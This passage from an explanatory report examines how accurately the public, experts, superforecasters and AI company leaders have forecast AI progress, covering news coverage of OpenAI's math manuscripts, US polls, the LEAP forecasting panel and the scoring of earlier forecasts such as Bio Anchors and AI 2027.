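| Outlet | Emphasis of the headline |
|---|---|
| The Free Press Journal (India) | Why the release is a big deal |
| International Business Times (Australia) | Hundreds of claimed breakthroughs, but experts urge caution |
| Mint (India) | Why mathematicians are concerned |
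| Infobae (Argentina), October 10 | An error forces OpenAI to withdraw three studies |

All four headlines are defensible, but someone who read only Infobae's would have learned about just three of the 722 manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explained the scale and low cost of the work well but didn't mention the withdrawals.

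Most of these articles drew on a few specialist publications. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* and *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, from Bulgaria's Fakti.bg, both relied on Retraction Watch and Nature. Infobae used Scientific American, New Scientist, The Verge and The Conversation. A reader who saw the same facts in three articles might have taken them as independently confirmed.

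Details also changed in the retelling. Fakti.bg reported OpenAI's statement that it had found the sign error in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, later reported that experts had found it. These versions give opposite impressions of how carefully OpenAI checks its own work.

Some cautious news reports made OpenAI's results sound less certain than they were. The Free Press Journal explained what Lean does, then added that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's claims. International Business Times noted that mathematicians often take months or years to accept a major result. Both statements suit the manuscripts without a Lean proof, but applying them to the whole release makes the 42% checked by computer sound as doubtful as the rest. Readers could easily conclude that the evidence for AI's progress in mathematics was still mostly OpenAI's own claims.

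OpenAI had published only the results it considered significant enough, so no reporter could say how often the model succeeds. That rate would have been more useful for judging the pace of progress than the number of manuscripts. Sutherland asked OpenAI to also list the problems the model couldn't solve. With that list, mathematicians could give the next model the same problems and count how many it solves.

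## How accurately does the public judge the pace?

About six in ten Americans think AI is moving too fast, and that share barely changes from poll to poll. These polls measure how people feel about the pace rather than what they know about it. Forecasts that researchers can check, such as the year in which AI will manage a particular task, are better evidence of how accurately people judge it.

### What pollsters ask

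In February 2026 Gottfried and colleagues asked Pew's panel whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, with "not sure" as an option. YouGov (2026) also asked how AI was advancing. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that AP-NORC asked about AI's development in the autumn. The poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* asked registered voters about the use of AI, which can spread quickly even if the models stay the same.

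| Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those who chose one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February (5,119 adults) | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 29 to June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, autumn | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Fox News (registered voters) | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | About 62% |

The figures in the first column look more consistent than they should. In Pew's poll 16% were unsure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so AP-NORC probably didn't offer an "unsure" option. People who have no opinion and can't say so may pick "about right", so the fall from 75% to 65% in the last column doesn't show that Americans became less concerned over the summer.

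The polls also differ on which age group is more uneasy. AP-NORC found more concern about speed among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Fox News found the reverse. Fox News asked about the use of AI, which might explain the difference, but YouGov asked how fast AI is advancing and also found younger adults more content. In its poll, 28% of those under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older people.

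In March 2026 Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults whether AI was developing faster than they had expected. Half (51%) said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. About six times as many people said "faster" as "not as fast", which suggests that many had underestimated AI's pace. But the answer depends on what each person expected. Someone who expected nothing from AI would say "faster" after seeing a chatbot write a decent letter, while a researcher who correctly expected time horizons to double every four months would say "about as fast".

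Quinnipiac's figures by generation support this reading. Among people born from 1997 to 2008, 64% said they knew at least a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers. Yet 54% of each group said AI was moving faster than they had expected.

Individuals can also believe that AI is improving quickly without objecting to the pace. A 62-year-old woman in Albuquerque told the Associated Press that AI progresses fast on its own and will keep doing so, and that the speed didn't really bother her. If Pew asked her, she might say the pace is about right, even though she expects more progress than many people who call it too fast.

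### What people know about AI

The Bryson Gillette pollsters also concluded that Americans' knowledge of AI was "broad, but not deep". Even people who know thoroughly what AI can do now can't judge how fast it is improving unless they also know what it could do at some earlier date. To measure how well people judge the pace, pollsters would need to ask about two dates, for example how long a programming task the best models could finish two years ago and how long a task they can finish today.

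People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor measure of how accurately they judge the pace of AI progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a yearly Ipsos survey, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries in 2025. More than half said they had a good understanding of what AI is. That share has hardly changed since 2022, although the best AI systems changed greatly over the same period.

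### How LEAP works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks for forecasts that researchers can later compare with events. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to run a survey about every month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe three groups of forecasters:

| Group | Number | Who they are | Median time per survey |
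|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | People with very accurate records, mostly from a US intelligence forecasting tournament | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | US adults, mostly recruits from the institute's earlier studies | 29 minutes |

Each survey has five or six questions. For a quantity such as a test score, people give the three values that they think the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The institute says in advance what data will settle each question. It uses outside figures for most questions and a later vote of the panel itself for a few.

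It also pays prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward people for stating what they believe. One common rule for yes-or-no questions sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100% and 0.25 if they hedge at 50%. Without such a rule, people who dislike AI might forecast little progress as a protest.

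The institute first invited about 2,600 of the most active participants in its earlier projects to join the public sample. Few of those who accepted were Republicans over 50 or people without education beyond high school, so the institute recruited more of both. It then weighted the answers by age, gender, race, income, education and party so that the sample resembled the US population. If a group makes up 10% of the country but 5% of the sample, its answers count roughly double.

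Weighting can't correct for how engaged these people are. A retired Republican who enjoys spending half an hour on forecasts for $8 represents many others who would never do so. If engaged people follow AI more closely, the true gap between experts and the public could be larger than LEAP shows. To check whether careless answers could explain the gap, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress.

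The expert sample has its own biases. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies were under-represented, at 8% instead of 18%. Reweighting the responses to correct for both imbalances hardly changed the results.

### The gap between the public and experts

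In the first three surveys, the public's median forecast showed less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. In the remaining 9% there was no statistically clear difference. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Some of the larger gaps were:

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
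| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of US adults who use an AI companion daily, 2040 | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that by 2040 AI matters at least as much as the printing press | 32% | 22% |

The public and experts both made forecasts that were far too low on FrontierMath, so the gap between their forecasts shows only that the public expects less progress than experts do.

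The two groups' forecasts also overlap a great deal. According to Murphy and colleagues, a randomly chosen expert was 16% more likely than chance to give a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public, which works out to about 58 times in 100 if we ignore ties. Being an AI expert is therefore a weak predictor of whether someone expects fast progress.

Most of the forecasts in the table also concern how widely people will use AI. A person who expects few driverless taxis by 2030 may think the technology will be ready but that cities won't allow it. The public's forecasts also weren't always lower than the experts'. Stanford HAI notes that the public expected AI to use more electricity than the experts did, and gave it a better chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

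The public expects more job disruption than experts do. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by Stanford HAI, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Many people seem to expect slower technical progress than experts do but worse consequences, which may partly explain why they say AI is moving too fast.

The *AI Index Report* also shows that summarising another organisation's survey can introduce errors. According to its highlights, experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030. The correct figure, given later in the same chapter, is 18%. A reader who saw only the highlights would think the experts' forecast was eight times the public's, when it was less than double.

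Policy specialists made forecasts similar to those of the other experts. The institute compared each pair of the four expert groups on every forecast, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20.

### When will AI finish a day's work?

In LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, superforecasters, experts and members of the public predicted when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

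The same survey asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On this question the public was close to the others, so we can compare each group's short-term forecast with its long-term one. The middle rows of this table continue the growth that each group expected for 2026, first as steady doubling and then in a straight line, with the same number of hours added each month:

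| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Eight hours, if the horizon keeps doubling | End of 2027 | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| Eight hours, if it grows in a straight line | Spring 2029 | September 2028 | July 2028 |
| Year the group gave | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

People often underestimate exponential growth by imagining a straight line. That would explain the superforecasters' answer, but the public's answer is about eight years later than even a straight line implies. The public must either expect progress to almost stop after 2026 or have answered the two questions without connecting them. The medians can also mislead, because the people who said three hours weren't necessarily the ones who said 2037.

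Another survey suggests that many people don't have a settled view. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how likely three scenarios for 2030 were. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all of those that would take five days. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

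The median respondent in every group, including the public, expected substantial advances by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 2037 for a model that can reliably do a day's programming. The question formats probably explain part of the difference. Karger and colleagues offered no scenario with less progress than the slow one, so even sceptics had to divide 100% among three scenarios in which AI can do at least half of those one-day jobs. LEAP's question about the year let sceptics name any date.

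### Did people change their minds?

In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP asked how much AI would matter by 2040. People placed it on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at level 7, as a technology of the decade, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute compared the average answers of people who took part both times:

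| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In 2025 the superforecasters were slightly closer to the public than to the experts. Nine months later they had almost caught up with the experts, and their distance from the public had doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. During those months coding agents had become useful, and Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. Superforecasters earned their reputation partly by revising their forecasts in response to news, so they may have followed the news more closely than the public, most of whom had no occasion to use a coding agent.

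Even the experts changed their answers only modestly. Of the experts and superforecasters combined, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

Americans seem to have become much more worried about AI's effect on work that year, without deciding that AI would matter much more by 2040. Quinnipiac University found that the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share of employed people worried that AI could make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Quinnipiac's respondents and questions were different from those behind the public's average, but the contrast with the small change in that average is large. Perhaps many Americans had already assumed in 2025 that AI would be important, and only later came to expect it to be bad for jobs.

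### The LEAP question that was misreported

LEAP's first survey also used the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. It asked what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world at that time. When the institute published the findings in November 2025, it misreported the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

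The share of votes an expert expects a scenario to get can differ a lot from the probability they give it. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 20% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The expert should answer 20%, even though they give the rapid scenario no chance. Another expert might think rapid progress is 30% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 10% to call it rapid if it isn't. That expert should answer 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%.

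Readers spotted the mistake within days, and the institute soon corrected the wording. It had chosen the odd design of asking about votes because it pays prizes for accuracy and so needs a countable result, and nobody can objectively settle whether progress has been "rapid". The correction can't fix the answers already given. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to having given a probability. We don't know how many others did the same, so the 23% isn't a reliable measure of either the probability or the expected vote share. This was one question of 18, and the gap between experts and the public also appears in forecasts with plain numerical answers. Karger and colleagues, several of whom are also LEAP authors, later asked people directly for their own probabilities.

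The institute has faced a second complaint about its summaries. In February 2026 it wrote that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment, the company that supplied LEAP's superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report gave a very different picture. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the reputation of human forecasters, but readers should still check a LEAP figure against the question the panel answered before relying on it.

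### Would better information change people's views?

The cleanest way to find out would be to show a random half of a sample evidence of AI's progress, then ask everyone the same questions. LEAP gives everyone background information and past figures along with the questions, so it offers some clues, though it wasn't designed as such an experiment.

Given those figures, members of the public forecast nearly the same 2026 time horizon as the experts did. This suggests that a lack of basic facts causes part of the usual gap, and that people can use such facts sensibly once they have them. But the same people expected the eight-hour model seven years later than the experts did. Telling people where AI stands may therefore improve their forecasts for the next year but do little for their forecasts for the next decade, which depend on whether they expect the trend to last.

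The two surveys on AI's importance, taken nine months apart, suggest the same thing. Members of LEAP's public panel were regularly invited to think about AI using recent data, an opportunity most Americans never get, yet their average answer changed by only 0.07. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether it would have changed even less without those invitations.

People's policy views may not depend much on how fast they think AI is improving. When Karger and colleagues asked about several responses to AI's economic effects, economists strongly favoured retraining workers (72%), but fewer supported a universal basic income (37%) or a job guarantee (14%). The public supported all three. In LEAP, the public expects slower progress than economists and other experts do, so if beliefs about pace determined policy views, we would expect the public to prefer the milder measures. People's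 incomes, politics and trust in employers probably matter more. Convincing everyone that AI was improving twice as fast as they thought could therefore leave support for these policies much the same.

### Outside the United States

LEAP's public sample is American, and so are the polls on speed. The Ipsos survey that Stanford HAI describes gives some idea of expectations elsewhere. It asked people whether products and services using AI would profoundly change their daily lives in the next three to five years. More than 80% agreed in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, and Malaysia's share had risen by nine percentage points in a year. People in North America and Europe generally expected less from AI.

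Apart from China, the countries with the highest expectations are not where companies build the leading models, so their people are unlikely to know more about the frontier, but they may see more AI in their jobs. In a University of Melbourne survey of 47 countries, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. The survey ran online and overrepresented young, urban and educated people in some poorer countries, so the true difference is probably smaller.

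Ipsos also asked people how likely AI was to replace their current job within five years. In both 2024 and 2025, 11% said "very likely" and 56% "not likely". As in LEAP, the average answer did not change, even though OpenAI released its first reasoning models between the two surveys and the time horizon of the best models grew several times over. People may have been right to think their own jobs were safe for five years, whatever the models could do.

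## Whose forecasts of AI progress have proved right?

In the LEAP panel's first surveys, in the summer of 2025, only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected a model to reach 90% on FrontierMath's main set of problems (Tiers 1–3) by the end of 2030. A model had scored 94% by September 2026.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compares this and other forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He says he underestimated it too.

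| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours in May 2026, about 4 on METR's later chart |
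| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters underestimated every outcome. Their forecasts were far too low for mathematics and programming tests, but much closer for how much people would use AI and pay for it.

### The largest miss

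A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences when AI would solve an unsolved math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. On September 8, 2026, about 28 years earlier than that forecast, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which gives a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, and released a version of the proof in Lean.

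The 2054 forecast is less exact than it looks. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent in this series of surveys gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment. The wording of a question can matter even more. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Even so, a different choice of curve probably would not have moved the forecast from 2054 to 2026.

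LEAP's panellists answered a similar question in August and September 2025. In *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public answered much the same. A straight line between the 2030 and 2040 figures reaches 50% in about 2037, some 17 years earlier than the researchers' median, though LEAP's question was also easier because substantial help counted. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

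Some of these low numbers came from the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and the only prize it has awarded took more than seven. Many panellists with low forecasts pointed out that this made a prize by 2027 or 2030 nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. The rules can't explain why experts put the chance by 2040 at only 60%.

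OpenAI says its new model has solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a result that surprised even the company. It set the model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on September 1, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who had expected such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that his company, working with a group of mathematicians, was close to solving one prize problem and expected to finish in 12 to 18 months. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. His forecast was about two months too early, and a different company solved the problem. LEAP's panellists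 with high forecasts often cited his statement, while those with low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed what companies say. People who discounted the company's claims about its own research made worse forecasts on this question, although discounting such claims is usually sensible.

### Earlier contests

Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake before. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what AI went on to do:

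| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, but individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

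An analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found a similar pattern in an earlier cash-prize contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

AI researchers have revised their forecasts quickly after such surprises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

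### The Bio Anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, from 2020, was the best-known attempt to calculate a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Cotra used five comparisons, including one with the human brain, to estimate how much computation it might take to train such a system. She then projected the growth of "effective" computation, which counts both extra hardware and more efficient algorithms, to find when it would reach that amount. Her estimates centred on the 2050s.

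*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report with anticipating the boom in AI spending but considers its forecast date for AGI about twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score that date, but one input to the forecast was clearly wrong. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while later data from Epoch AI put the annual gain at about 200%, or threefold.

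Hardware for training grew about 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective computation grows nearly elevenfold a year and increases a thousandfold in 2.9 years. If they improve 30% a year, it grows 4.7-fold a year and takes 4.5 years to do so.

Cotra's main source was a study of how much computing it took to match an image classifier from 2012. That amount had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined test would overstate progress towards general intelligence. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, than on easy ones. Her correction was therefore in the wrong direction. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

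### People who follow AI closely

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI's progress over the following year in a survey by the AI Digest. They mostly found it through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

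| Measure, end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

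This is the best record of any large group here, but the FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly because of when some respondents answered. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 24% while the survey was open. That was already higher than earlier respondents had expected for the end of 2025, and later respondents gave much higher forecasts.

The respondents were enthusiasts who expected faster progress than almost anyone, yet many underestimated revenue growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew nearly fivefold. They also expected the public to become far more worried than it did.

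People betting play money on the site Manifold also expected faster progress than LEAP's experts did. In July 2025, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* implied a 57% chance of that score by the end of 2026. Soon afterwards, LEAP's median expert forecast a score of 75% for 2030. The bettors later grew more cautious. In April 2026, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* put the chance at 35%, and a model passed 85% within five months. But Epoch AI's corrections to the problems in June had raised scores, which bettors could hardly have foreseen.

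### When would AI match the forecasters?

Superforecasters came closest to predicting when AI would catch up with them at forecasting. Good Judgment reports that the median superforecaster in LEAP expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test built from questions about future events. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched superforecasters. The article's author had written a year earlier that models still couldn't compete with the best people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup in September.

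*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI has caught up with the professionals but hasn't clearly beaten them, so the forecast of 2028 could still prove too early or too late. Nate Silver's forecast looks much worse. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, quote him as expecting AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

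### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, the month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, erred in the other direction by predicting changes too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. One prediction was that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, after six months, so the pace was about a third on a simple count of months.

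AI 2027 predicted faster progress than its authors now think has occurred. In February 2026 they put the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Accuracy varied considerably between predictions. The scenario expected the best model to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. AI's contribution to AI research was behind schedule, largely because the authors had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025.

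The scenario ends with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, around the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the same events would take 43 months and finish in late 2028, and at 65% they would take 49 months and finish in spring 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a further delay because computing power and research staff can't keep growing so quickly. They presented the scenario as the most likely single course of events, but their median dates were later.

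*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, but so far it has been off by only months, and Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem was off by decades.

The scenario did worse outside technology. In it, China brings its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason and later become agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, but neither happened as he described.

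### What company leaders promised

Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the deadlines haven't passed:

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI exceeds any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Not yet; one year left |
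| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI probably during President Trump's term | Open until January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years | Not yet; open until May 2030 |
| Elon Musk, August 2025 | AI and robots replace all jobs by 2030 | Open, with no sign of it so far |

At the end of 2025, the best models still failed most FrontierMath problems and could finish a five-hour programming task only about half the time, so Musk's first prediction was clearly wrong. The others are hard to score even once their dates arrive, because "could reach" fits almost any outcome and there is no agreed test for "almost all things".

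LEAP avoids this with a strict definition of AGI. A system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly mental work, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects most of the panel to agree by 2050 that such a system exists, if it ever does, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2047. Those dates are two decades later than the leaders' dates, and nobody yet knows which are closer.

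Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb for the leaders' short-term claims, that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Nobody has tested whether the same ratio applies to longer forecasts, but if it does, what Amodei forecast within three years could take nine.

### Jobs and growth

Forecasts of slow change have been the most accurate about the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one, though there are signs of weaker demand for young workers in some occupations exposed to AI.

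Economists, superforecasters and the public also expect modest effects later. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises the forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for different speeds of AI progress. Respondents expected moderate progress to raise annual economic growth by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year.

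Correctly forecasting AI's effect on the economy so far hasn't required much insight. Someone who understood that companies adopt new tools slowly would have forecast little change by 2026, and so would someone who thought AI was useless, but their forecasts for 2035 would differ.

### Why were so many forecasts too slow?

Many people misread low test scores. Todd admits that he hadn't fully appreciated how much a rise from 2% to 4% meant. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, with slow gains near zero, fast ones in the middle and slow ones again near 100%. The log-odds of a score p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)), turns that curve into a straight line:

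| Rise in score | Log-odds before and after | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | −3.89 to −3.18 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | −2.20 to −1.39 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | −2.20 to −1.99 | 0.20 |

Going from 2% to 4% is therefore almost as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as big as going from 10% to 12%. Someone who thinks in percentage points treats the first and last steps as equal because both are two points.

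Forecasts depend on the scale used to extrapolate scores. FrontierMath's best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. Adding another 38 points would give 78% at the end of 2026, while repeating the same rise in log-odds would give 96%, close to the 94% that a model reached in September. The log-odds forecast also depends on the starting point, and would have been only 58% if the line had started from o3's 24% in December 2024.

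Forecasters also doubted that the recent pace would last. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or give way to the older, slower one, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between them. A year later, forecasters were similarly cautious about the time horizon. The experts predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which implies that the horizon would double about every seven months from April, as in METR's original estimate. At METR's newer rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April to 5.8 by the end of the year. Todd, who had by then corrected his earlier mistake, predicted six.

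By August 2026, AI models were settling open questions in mathematics by the hundred. Many people had thought that solving set problems wouldn't lead to new discoveries. A mathematician on LEAP's panel contrasted the Olympiad, where gifted students spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, with prize problems that can take up a whole career. Others wrote that AI would need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or an entirely different design. Todd also expected a larger gap between the two kinds of problem. These doubts were reasonable, since somebody already knows the answer to a set problem, and in August 2025 models solved fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. The models that settled the open questions a year later were of the same general kind, with more training and far more computing time.

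Some errors had nothing to do with AI's abilities. Many of the AI Digest's forecasters set their Cybench figures too low because they thought fear of scrutiny would keep companies from publishing high scores on a hacking test, but the companies published them.

### How far can the record be trusted?

A tally made in 2026 is bound to exaggerate how often forecasters underestimated progress. A forecast of 75% for 2030 is proved too low as soon as a model scores 94% in 2026, but a forecast of 99% for 2030 can't be proved too high until 2030, even if progress is about to stall. Forecasts for dates that have already passed don't have this problem, and they look more balanced. In the AI Digest's survey, two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were clearly too slow and one was too fast. Forecasters did underestimate progress, but Todd's claim that "almost everyone" did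 fits mathematics and revenue better than AI as a whole.

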